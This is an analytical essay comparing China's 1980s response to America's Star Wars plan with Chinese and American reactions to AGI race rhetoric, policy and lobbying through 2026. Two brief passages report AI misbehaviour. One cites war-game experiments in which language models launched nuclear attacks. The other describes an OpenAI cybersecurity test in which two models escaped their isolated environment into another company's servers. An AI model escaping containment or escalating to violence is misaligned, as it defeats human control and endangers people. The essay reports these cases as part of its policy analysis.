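On 3 March 1986, four senior scientists who had worked on China's nuclear weapons bypassed the bureaucracy and wrote directly to Deng Xiaoping, the country's most powerful leader. One of them asked Deng's son-in-law to deliver the letter. The covering note mentioned America's "Star Wars Plan" and the reactions it would cause around the world. The proposal warned that if China did not act now, it would fall too far behind ever to recover (quoted in Beijing Institute of Technology, 2023). Many Americans now give the same warning about losing a race to AGI.

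Two days later Deng called the proposal very important and asked for a quick decision. The result was the 863 Programme, named after the year and month of the letter. When officials asked one of the scientists for a budget, he suggested 10 million yuan. The government approved 10 billion, about half of China's annual defence budget.

Fisher's claim in *The PLA's High-Tech Future* that China launched the programme "in response to" SDI is too simple, because the premier, Zhao Ziyang, had his own reasons for wanting one. He had been reading *The Third Wave*, in which the American futurist Alvin Toffler predicted an economy based on computers and biotechnology. A Chinese translation came out in March 1983, the same month as Reagan's speech. That October, Zhao told officials that a "New Technological Revolution" was coming and that China might be able to skip some stages of industrial development.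 The four scientists began their proposal with an analysis of this revolution. The dates alone can't show whether Reagan or Toffler did more to start the debate.

Chinese accounts also differ in how much they discuss SDI. Kankanews begins its history of the programme with Reagan's speech but also describes new technology plans in the Soviet bloc, Western Europe and Japan. *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, attributes the scientists' proposal more generally to "new technology revolution and competition".

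How China spent the money is further evidence that domestic aims mattered. Over four months, officials consulted about 200 experts, some of whom wanted to concentrate on weapons. Deng ruled in April that the programme should develop technologies with both civilian and military uses, with civilian uses first. *“Two Bombs, One Satellite” and Innovation in Engineering Technology* (Du Xiangwan, 2019) lists the same priority among the programme's guiding principles. Du was the chief scientist of the programme's laser group, whose work came closest to SDI's. But nearly a third of the money went to biotechnology and about a quarter to information technology. The programme also revived the idea of sending Chinese astronauts into space, which China's leaders debated until they approved it in 1992.

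SDI probably helped the four scientists most by making a familiar argument urgent. They could point to a superpower investing heavily in new technology and ask whether China could risk waiting. Deng agreed, but he used the money mainly for his own goal of economic growth.

### The speech and the money

The speech quickly led to discussion in both countries, but spending followed slowly. Meanwhile, the United States formally established SDI by presidential directive in January 1984 and set up an office to run it in March. Podvig says the scale of the plan became clear only then. The Soviet packages of 1985 and the Chinese letter of 1986 were therefore responses to a funded American organisation as well as to a speech.

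Other American policies also alarmed Moscow. About 80% of Reagan's speech concerned the need to rearm against the Soviet Union, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Late in 1983 the United States began putting new nuclear missiles in Europe. In 1985 officials in Washington debated whether to stop observing the SALT II limits on nuclear forces, and Podvig thinks that debate contributed to the Soviet decision in July.

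If the United States had funded the same research quietly, Soviet engineers would probably still have asked for money, because they saw SDI as a continuation of American space research they already knew about. The speech gave lobbyists in two countries a famous example to use with politicians who knew little about lasers. Its nickname came from an opponent, Senator Edward Kennedy, who attacked "reckless Star Wars schemes" straight after the speech. Three years later, the Chinese scientists used the name to win over Deng.

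Reagan's announcement redirected some foreign spending and made other spending easier to approve, but neither country tried to match the whole American programme. An AGI declaration might have a faster effect. When Trump said in 2026 that whoever wins AI wins, Chinese officials could already see American data centres, export controls and working AI models. Soviet planners had no SDI budget to study in 1983, so the Chinese position was more like theirs in 1985, when the United States was already funding the programme.

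## How China has responded to American claims about AGI

Podvig could reconstruct the Soviet response to SDI from a Communist Party adviser's private papers. Outside researchers have no similar source for Chinese AI policy, so they have to rely on published plans, official statements and the remarks of individual Chinese people, which deserve different amounts of weight. A plan or an import rule is policy, because it changes what officials and companies do. A minister's essay or an article in a Party journal is a signal, which shows what the leadership will let people print but not what it has decided. A comment from a professor, an engineer or a conference guest is an anecdote.

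### The official plans

China's main AI policy since the American declarations began is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, which doesn't mention AGI. It aims to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, with adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The English translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an essay by two Chinese military academics, gives these figures and considers the initiative an industrial policy rather than a plan to build the most advanced models. Chan (2026) testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI, but wanted a general-purpose technology that would speed up many industries at once.

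The AI+ initiative came out a month after the Trump administration announced a race for "global dominance". Chinese officials had probably written most of it by then, so it is weak evidence of how they reacted to the announcement. The five-year plan of March 2026 is a better test, because its drafters had time to read "Situational Awareness", the Manhattan Project recommendation and the AI Action Plan. It goes a little further than AI+, with a cautious phrase about exploring paths to general AI, but its urgent language is about American export controls. According to Chan, the plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through them, above all in chips.

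Even the cautious phrase is hard to interpret, because the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Ó hÉigeartaigh has warned that English readers confuse the two. Su and Jia (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, use the term for a technology that has already made important breakthroughs, and they give large language models as its leading example, so they can't mean a machine that equals people at nearly everything. An analyst who always translates the term as AGI will mistake documents about chatbots and factory software for evidence of a Chinese AGI programme. The essay's translator thinks Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, made this mistake in October 2025 when he argued that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. But the ambiguity also means that a ministry that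 did want AGI could state that goal in a public plan and foreigners would still disagree about what it meant.

China's treatment of American chips is good evidence that it wasn't rushing to build AGI. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought the winner would dominate everyone else, would have wanted every chip it could get. Beijing's choice makes more sense for a government that expects a long contest and fears depending on a supplier that could cut it off. Such a government could still be just as ambitious as one in a hurry.

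### What Chinese companies want

Some Chinese companies say they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it his company's destination. Zhipu was founded several years before "Situational Awareness" appeared, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, says the founders' aim was to find out what AGI ultimately is. Brookings also names Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, but describes these people as exceptions in an industry that mostly competes on efficiency, winning users and putting AI into cars, phones and robots.

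Chinese AI companies also have much less computing power and money than American ones. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had between 10 and 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

Yet the best Chinese models are close behind. Chan put the gap at several months or more in April 2026. Sebastian Raschka calculated in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" that by early December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available American models by about three months. Chinese engineers have found many ways to save computing power. Some Chinese laboratories have also trained their models on the answers of American ones, so part of China's progress comes from America's. The small gap therefore shows that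 Chinese companies are capable, not that the state is racing.

If the United States declared AGI a superweapon, China could respond by speeding up its own work or by considering sabotage. Either response could appeal to China's leaders, because the country is close to the United States in models but far behind in chips.

Chinese developers have also begun to talk about AI that improves itself, the process that is supposed to lead to an intelligence explosion. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told policymakers and investors in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year and that she could already see a practical way to achieve it. She wasn't responding to Anthropic's widely discussed announcement that it was getting closer to self-improving AI, which came about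 two months later. A company with few chips and researchers also has good commercial reasons to automate research.

By November this talk was more common. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". He thinks Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If he is right, they have accepted the less dangerous part of the American claim, because a decisive strategic advantage depends mostly on superintelligence.

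### Soldiers and security officials

The closest Chinese equivalent of the superweapon framing is an article published on 21 January 2025 in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's armed forces. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who wrote it, work at the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu, a former major general, designed the military's first large computer system for war games. Rong and Hu spell out the Chinese term once and then use the English letters "AGI", which their translator takes as a sign that they mean human-level AI.

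Rong and Hu argue that AGI could speed up science itself and make attacking so much easier than defending that a state's best defence would be to strike first. They disagree with people who think AGI would only improve existing weapons. They expect a new arms race as AGI makes weapons cheaper, and warn that governments may overestimate an enemy's AGI because nobody has used it in war. They want AI to stay under human control, but end by telling readers to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike".

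The essay came two months after an American commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, but Rong and Hu don't mention the commission or any American official. They cite the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton on whether people can control something cleverer than themselves, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari on machines that master language. They also discuss American experiments in which language models playing war games suddenly launched nuclear attacks. Chinese officers could apparently reach alarming conclusions about AGI from published research, without prompting from American politicians.

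The PLA Daily essay is a signal, because military editors check what the newspaper prints, but the essay's translator found no visible follow-up. In 2025 and 2026 Chinese military writers turned to practical matters such as buying equipment and using DeepSeek's models. China's military planners may still be discussing AGI in private. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that China was not racing, but he concedes that he could see nothing of the defence sector.

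Chinese security officials have reacted more visibly to the American military's use of AI than to American claims about AGI. In an April 2026 article, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed technological competition between great powers as one of six kinds of threat to China. According to Trivium China (2026), a research firm, he pointed to the use of AI to identify targets, combine intelligence and support decisions in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Because these systems already existed and were used in a real war, Chinese officers could study them much as they had studied AlphaGo.

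### Replies to the Manhattan Project and the Action Plan

"Why a US AI 'Manhattan Project' could backfire" describes the conversations the writer Benjamin Todd had during two weeks in China. He found plenty of technical competence but little money or political will behind AGI. When he asked what might make the government take AGI seriously, most people said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a prominent US government AI project would do it fastest, especially if its stated aim was American dominance. Todd concluded that Americans who wanted to keep their lead should stay quiet and hope that nothing changed. If they went ahead with a project, he thought they would need much stricter export controls.

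This anecdote is the most direct Chinese support for the critics' prediction, but it is about what might happen, and it concerns a project as well as the words used to justify it. In November 2025, Trump did something similar to the suggested trigger when he launched the Genesis Mission and described a race for "global technology dominance". Four months later, China's five-year plan contained only its cautious phrase about general AI. The comparison is rough, because the Genesis Mission is a science programme and Chinese officials had surely drafted much of their plan before it launched. Still, in April 2026 Chan saw no official Chinese goal of reaching AGI.

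A Chinese participant at the 2025 Shanghai meeting complained that the AI Action Plan had already hurt advocates of safety guardrails. That would be a serious harm even if China spent nothing extra on AGI, but the remark is a single anecdote, and other reactions to the plan were calmer.

Di Dongsheng is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets officials from China's economic planning agency and foreign ministry. *China's AI Strategy* is an essay he wrote for a university journal in September 2025. In it, he discussed the Action Plan and still advised China not to copy the Americans. He compares the American pursuit of AGI to a Daoist's search for immortality. He says Americans fear that China will reach AGI first and hope to win the whole contest by beating China to it, but that the breakthrough may never come. He calls the dream of superintelligence a comfort for an American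 industry facing hard competition from China.

Di does want China to compete for customers. He recommends using subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary. But an American who heard only that a Chinese government adviser wanted to seize territory in AI might easily mistake this for a call to race to AGI.

Su and Jia criticize the framing more directly. They argue that comparing AI to nuclear weapons leads people to overlook how differently the two technologies work and spread. They say it also leads people to treat AI as a new Cold War between two countries, which leaves out everyone else. Yang Jianlei (2026), writing in the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts*, warns that treating AI as a kind of digital life or an all-powerful black box could cause strategic misjudgement. He describes it as a tool of production,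 like earlier machines. He also says that outside pressure often stimulates innovation, but he means the lack of advanced chips, not American speeches.

Party newspapers have also criticized the American pursuit of superintelligence without calling for a Chinese one. In January 2026 People's Daily (2026) published a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Peng complained that some developed countries were developing superintelligence at full speed. Zeng answered that humanity had to avoid an arms race. He said a country might build the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for everyone would require cooperation. He thought it was better to slow down a little than to rush into disaster. In February China Daily published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better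 slow than sorry".

The Action Plan may have weakened Chinese advocates of caution, but six months later the Party's main newspaper was printing their case. The newspaper may have done this partly to make China look more responsible than the United States, but an editor who wanted to prepare readers for a crash programme would be very unlikely to choose Zeng.

### "Fear-mongering" and "super intelligence"

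American statements about AI now reach Chinese readers within days. On 8 September 2026 the news site Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI might destroy humanity within the decade. By 10 September a Chinese news site had carried a Global Times report about it, which Cowhig (2026) translates in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a letter asking the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI.

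Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). This was China's best-known official reaction to American AI rhetoric in 2026. Guo was rejecting a warning against racing, with its talk of extinction and calls to slow down, rather than answering Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins!", which appeared at about the same time.

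Many people in China thought the Americans wanted a slowdown for the same reason they had wanted chip controls, which was to stay ahead. Amodei gave them grounds for this suspicion by repeating in his letter that the United States should not sell China advanced chips. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called the letter self-serving and noted that it came just as the gap between Chinese and American models was shrinking. The consultant George Chen said Xi saw AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power and would not ask America's permission to speed up or slow down.

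In a widely shared post, Shengyu Liu, an engineer at DeepSeek, compared Anthropic getting advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. American advocates of racing make the same argument, but Liu put an American company in Germany's place. Liu wanted cheap, open AI for everyone, not a Chinese state programme. One post is only anecdotal evidence, but it shows that the superweapon framing can appear in China as a fear of American companies.

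The government dismissed the Americans but still acknowledged the dangers of AI. On 13 September Chen Yixin had published another essay, on six main risks of AI. According to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026), they included a threat to the security of China's political system. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times columnist thought Beijing worried less about rogue machines than about people using AI to tear society apart. Newsweek Japan's *China's AI Double Fear* (2026) describes a government speeding up AI to avoid falling behind the United States, while preparing national measures to control it.

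China's response to the "super intelligence" label was much friendlier. After Xi visited Washington in late September, the White House said the two governments had agreed to use the term, Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a weaker statement from the Chinese Foreign Ministry on 26 September. The spokesperson said China respected the American choice of term, added that AI was still developing, and invited further discussion.

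The ministry treated the official announcement about "super intelligence" as a question of vocabulary, although the announcement could have alarmed a government looking for signs of an American bid for domination. The ministry had good reason to be polite the day after a state visit, so its answer is weak evidence of how Chinese intelligence analysts took the new name. Still, it had an easy opportunity to complain if Beijing was frightened, and it did not do so.

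### Two summits and an article

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Washington, Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. The White House announced a channel for talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a further exchange in November, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Kreps told ABC News that both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that strong joint action was very difficult because both believed AI was valuable for global competition. Paul Triolo said before the meeting that Xi wanted serious talks on the safety of the most advanced models, but that the two governments had no basic agreement on which models to test or how.

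Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi again called for human control. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's official record of the meeting was short and added little detail, according to jacquesthibs. The dialogue channel is a modest policy, but the guardrails are only a signal until someone specifies them.

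On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflicted with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article doesn't call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's own view rather than a new policy. Some Chinese readers understood "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

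The journal had been moving in this direction for months. In July Wen Ping (2026), a *Qiushi* commentator writing under a pen name, argued that technology should always remain a human tool. Nine days later Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on the journal's website about an accident at OpenAI, in which two models escaped their isolated test environment during a cybersecurity test and got into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Zhong took this as evidence that loss of control was a real risk, and blamed the United States for putting the market before safety. Zhong also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting their own security above that of others.

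American advocates of racing expect an intelligence explosion to let the country that reaches it first dominate the rest. *Qiushi* warned that such an explosion could endanger everybody. A Chinese leader who accepted that warning would have less reason to race, unless that leader also thought Chinese engineers could control the AI.

### Talks, racing or both

Very few of these responses have a clear connection to an American declaration.

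| Chinese response | Most likely prompt | Grade | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI+ and the five-year plan** | Economic aims and chip controls | Policy | Wider use of AI, more Chinese chips |
| **Limits on H200 imports** | Fear of dependence | Policy | Self-reliance |
| **PLA Daily essay** | Western research on AI | Signal | Military preparation and caution |
| **Zeng's interview** | American work on superintelligence | Signal | Going more slowly |
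| **"Fear-mongering" remark** | Extinction warnings and calls for a slowdown | Signal | Refusing to slow down |
| **Dialogue channel** | Summit diplomacy and shared dangers | Policy | Talks |
| **Qiushi article** | Unclear, perhaps accidents and coming talks | Signal | Safety |
| **Suggestion made to Todd** | Possible American state project | Anecdote | Racing |
| **Shanghai participant's remark** | AI Action Plan | Anecdote | Weaker safeguards |

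Critics of the declarations can point to the poor reception of Amodei's proposal in China. In January People's Daily printed a Chinese scientist's plea to go more slowly, but in September a government spokesperson dismissed similar advice from Americans. Years of American talk about dominance may have convinced the Chinese that any American proposal for restraint was a trick. If so, the declarations damaged the trust that an agreement would need, even though they hadn't yet produced a Chinese crash programme. Critics can also argue that the five-year plan's phrase about general AI might mark the start of one.

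China had other reasons for suspicion, which weakens this argument. The United States had spent four years trying to keep advanced chips out of China, and Amodei wanted it to continue. A country that is behind also has an obvious reason to reject a proposal that might keep it there, however tactfully the leading country makes it. Zeng was asking developed countries to slow down, which would hurt China much less than a limit on its own companies.

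People who think China would race anyway can point to its companies. Zhipu set out to explore AGI before the declarations, DeepSeek's founder calls AGI his goal, and Luo talked about self-evolving AI at a state-backed event. Their models are now about three months behind the American ones. All of this would probably have happened even if Aschenbrenner had never written his essay. But this evidence concerns companies, which can pursue AGI for profit or prestige. The state's plans give less support to this view, and its refusal of American chips counts against the idea that the government is determined to reach AGI first.

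Supporters of naming the stakes have a third account. American talk about the power and danger of AI became much louder during 2026. By November the two presidents were discussing guardrails, and the Party's theoretical journal was publishing on human survival. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks would both have expected Chinese leaders to take AI more seriously as the evidence grew, and Hendrycks at least hoped this would make both governments more careful.

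The sequence fits, but the statements that came closest to starting talks were warnings about losing control, not claims that the winner would dominate. Some cooperation also began before both the warnings and the claims. In April, the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other Western scientists in London (Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, 2026). They warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill could carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage today. The meeting was the fifth in a series that began in October 2023, eight months before "Situational Awareness". Preventing terrorists and criminals from misusing AI was also a likely subject for the Washington summit, and both governments could want that without believing in a decisive strategic advantage.

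China is engaged in talks while its companies race to build better AI, but the superweapon framing isn't the best explanation for either. The public record shows no Chinese state programme to reach AGI first, and only anecdotes connect declaring AGI a superweapon to faster or less careful Chinese work. These findings may not be final, because the Soviet Union took more than two years to approve its main packages of research in response to SDI, and Trump's Action Plan will not be two years old until July 2027.

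## How the United States has responded to claims about Chinese AI

American policy on AI is easier to trace than Chinese policy because much of the argument takes place in commission reports, congressional hearings and companies' letters to the government. These records show how Americans reacted to China's stated ambitions, and that many learned about those ambitions from other Americans who wanted action.

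### From a Chinese plan to an American commission

China's 2017 plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) reports that some people in the American military and Silicon Valley scoffed at the plan until a speech by Eric Schmidt, then chair of Google's parent company, made them take it seriously. In that speech, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), Schmidt described the plan as "pretty simple": China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030.

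The claim became stronger as others repeated it. The Washington Examiner's *Google*, a news report on the speech, began with a warning that China's military planned to "dominate" the industry. Schmidt had attributed the goal to the Chinese government, though he also expected China to use AI for military purposes. The CNAS article gave 2025, not 2030, as the year by which China had announced it would lead the world.

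According to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), Schmidt disliked the term "arms race", partly because he thought it limiting or simply wrong to define AI as a weapon. He expected the American lead to last about five more years. He wanted more money for basic research and easier immigration for computer scientists, including Iranians he hoped to hire for Google. He compared the moment to the launch of Sputnik, which led to the creation of NASA, and said he didn't care whether fear or leadership produced a similar effort now.

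The Trump administration was then proposing to cut research spending, so neither the plan nor the speech immediately affected the budget. But The Washington Times (2021) reports that a 2018 defence bill created the National Security Commission on AI. Schmidt became its chair, and his vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary who had attended the 2017 speech. Work had told Breaking Defense (2017) that the economic growth China expected from AI was "quite stunning".

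The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its final report in March 2021. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans". They asked for $40 billion for AI research, about $35 billion for chip manufacturing and a new White House council on technology. They didn't claim that AGI would give its first owner lasting dominance. According to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, the commission also opposed a complete break with China, which it thought would hurt Americans.

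Transformer credits the report with lasting influence. The commission wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The commission also wanted tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among the officials behind the much broader controls of October 2022.

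China's plan therefore had some influence in Washington, but Schmidt and Work had other reasons for their recommendations. They pointed out that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made most of the world's most advanced chips, and that a chip shortage had recently cost an American carmaker about $2.5 billion. Both would have been good reasons to build chip factories in the United States even if China had never published a plan for AI.

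### The "AGI Manhattan Project" of 2017

In the same year as the Chinese plan, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. This account comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor covered on 6 April 2026 in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). According to Kanchwala's summary of the investigation, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026), intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

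That is one official's judgement, made afterwards, and it doesn't prove that Altman knew the claim was false. China had big plans for AI in 2017, and he may have heard an exaggerated account of them. No other American claim about Chinese AI in these years was so easy to check. A secret national programme would have needed staff, money and computers, and intelligence agencies are good at looking for these. They can't check a general claim that America is in a race with China in the same way, because people can make it without referring to a specific programme.

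### The reaction to DeepSeek

American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value in a single day in response to R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Huw Roberts's RUSI commentary *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* Investors were alarmed partly by DeepSeek's low costs. The company had spent $5.6 million on training its earlier V3 model, compared with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, though the DeepSeek figure excluded much of the cost of hardware, staff and experiments. Trump called R1 a "wakeup call", according to Defense One's *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app*.

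Roberts thought comparisons with Sputnik were mistaken. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips it bought before American export controls covered them, and its founder said getting chips was the company's biggest problem. Western companies had already experimented with many of DeepSeek's techniques. Roberts doubted that China would overtake the United States in advanced AI in the medium term, and nearly two years later it still hasn't.

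It is hard to find an American policy that DeepSeek's R1 caused. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI when David Sacks cited R1 as proof that Trump was right to revoke it. Trump ordered the AI Action Plan three days after R1's release, before the stock market reacted. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate data-centre project also became public that month, but a project of that size takes more than a few days to plan.

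The government later blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules, but then reversed the decision. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told Trump that America was better off if China depended on American chips. If the government had concluded from R1 that it was in a race to AGI, it probably would not have accepted that argument.

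### What companies want from the race

In "When the chips are down", a paper dated 28 April 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim describe companies using the prospect of a Chinese victory to lobby for government contracts, looser rules and restrictions on competitors. Transformer published an article drawn from the paper.

Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "America Must Win the AI War". Later that year, however, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

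Companies have cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate them since at least 2018. That year, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. By 2020 politicians were using the argument too. Will Hurd, a congressman, said that breaking up great American companies was no way to out-compete China (Vanian, 2020). In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website carried the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission to the government on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its request for looser copyright rules on training data.

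The claim that the United States is racing China on AI has been used to support opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States must keep advanced chips out of China to stay ahead, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them. Biden and Trump also both talked about beating China, but Biden adopted safety rules and strict chip controls, while Trump removed the safety rules and allowed more chip sales.

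Invoking China does not always get a policy enacted. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters said that America would otherwise lose to China, but the ban never became law. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was therefore exaggerating when she told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Companies would have opposed most AI regulation even if China had no AI industry, so examples of lobbying can't show how much the argument about China adds.

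### Giving up regulation to win

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the argument against rules the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters want the United States to accept some risks to safety and privacy now, win the race, and then use its lead to write the rules. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts national security as the goal but says deregulation would achieve it only if the lead lasted, regulation really slowed companies down, and the extra speed improved security more than the abandoned rules would have.

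He doubts all of this. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so he thinks a country would be giving up lasting protection for a brief advantage. Aschenbrenner could reply that a brief advantage is enough if an intelligence explosion begins during it. But several of the Trump officials who favour deregulation don't expect AGI soon, so they need another reason to value a lead of a few months, such as the customers an American company might win and keep.

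Lobbyists often argue that America shouldn't regulate AI because China won't slow down. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, answers that China's AI industry is among the most heavily regulated in the world. Abiri sees a milder version of the Regulation Sacrifice in Beijing, which in 2023 dropped a proposal to license all generative AI services in advance. He admits that his evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial. The two accounts are compatible, because the final Chinese rules still required security assessments and political control of content.

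The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that American AI companies called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023. Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against a minor safety provision. China was a competitor throughout this period, and the institute links the companies' change in position to growing political support for deregulation.

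### Sincere advocates and real competitors

A claim that makes a company money can still be true, and the company's leaders can believe it. Transformer accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Matheny had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford before he worked on chip policy. In private, where a slogan would have been of little use, Biden's officials were unusually blunt about beating China.

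China does have capable AI models. Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, wrote in 2026 that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. He concedes that American officials may have intelligence the public hasn't seen. Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies do business in China, so he knows the industry well but may be inclined to favour trade.

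He still thinks the loudest supporters of the decisive-advantage theory are AI companies and their investors. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly complained in an earlier paper, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, that many prominent promoters of the race stood to gain from it through investments, permissive regulation and political influence.

According to Graylin, neither the US nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. If he is right, DeepSeek's R1 model was a real achievement but not the product of a national race.

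### Home audiences and foreign listeners

American executives usually talk about China to influence voters, Congress or a regulator, but Chinese officials can read what they say. In August 2026 Zuckerberg published a statement calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which Rendall and colleagues quote as an example of the race narrative. Although an American legislator might take this as a plea for lighter regulation, a Chinese official could reasonably see it as evidence that one of America's largest companies wants to hold China back.

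Chinese officials also have reason to connect American AI companies with the government. Patell and Guest point to Pentagon awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, used to be a managing director at Scale AI. A Chinese analyst who dismissed everything these companies said as lobbying would miss some information about American policy.

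Americans treated China's 2017 AI plan in much the same way. It consisted largely of instructions for Chinese ministries, local governments and companies, but Schmidt took it as a warning to the United States, telling his audience, "They have announced their strategy!"

Race talk also makes it harder for Americans to argue for cooperation. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders met with two Chinese scientists for a discussion on Capitol Hill and called for more international regulation of AI. Conservatives attacked him for associating with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. But by November Bessent was describing points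 of agreement with China, so such attacks don't always prevent talks.

### Words, capabilities or retelling

America's most important measure against Chinese AI, the chip controls of October 2022, came more than two years before R1. According to Transformer, a major reason for concern in 2021 was the rapid progress of American AI, including OpenAI's GPT-3. Officials worried about what China might do with similar systems, so their fear was partly a reaction to American capabilities.

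Beliefs about China probably mattered most for the export controls, because the controls cost American companies sales and would have made no sense without a Chinese rival. Those beliefs mattered less for deregulation, which many companies wanted anyway. DeepSeek's R1 strongly affected share prices and politicians' language, but its effect on policy is hard to separate from plans that already existed.

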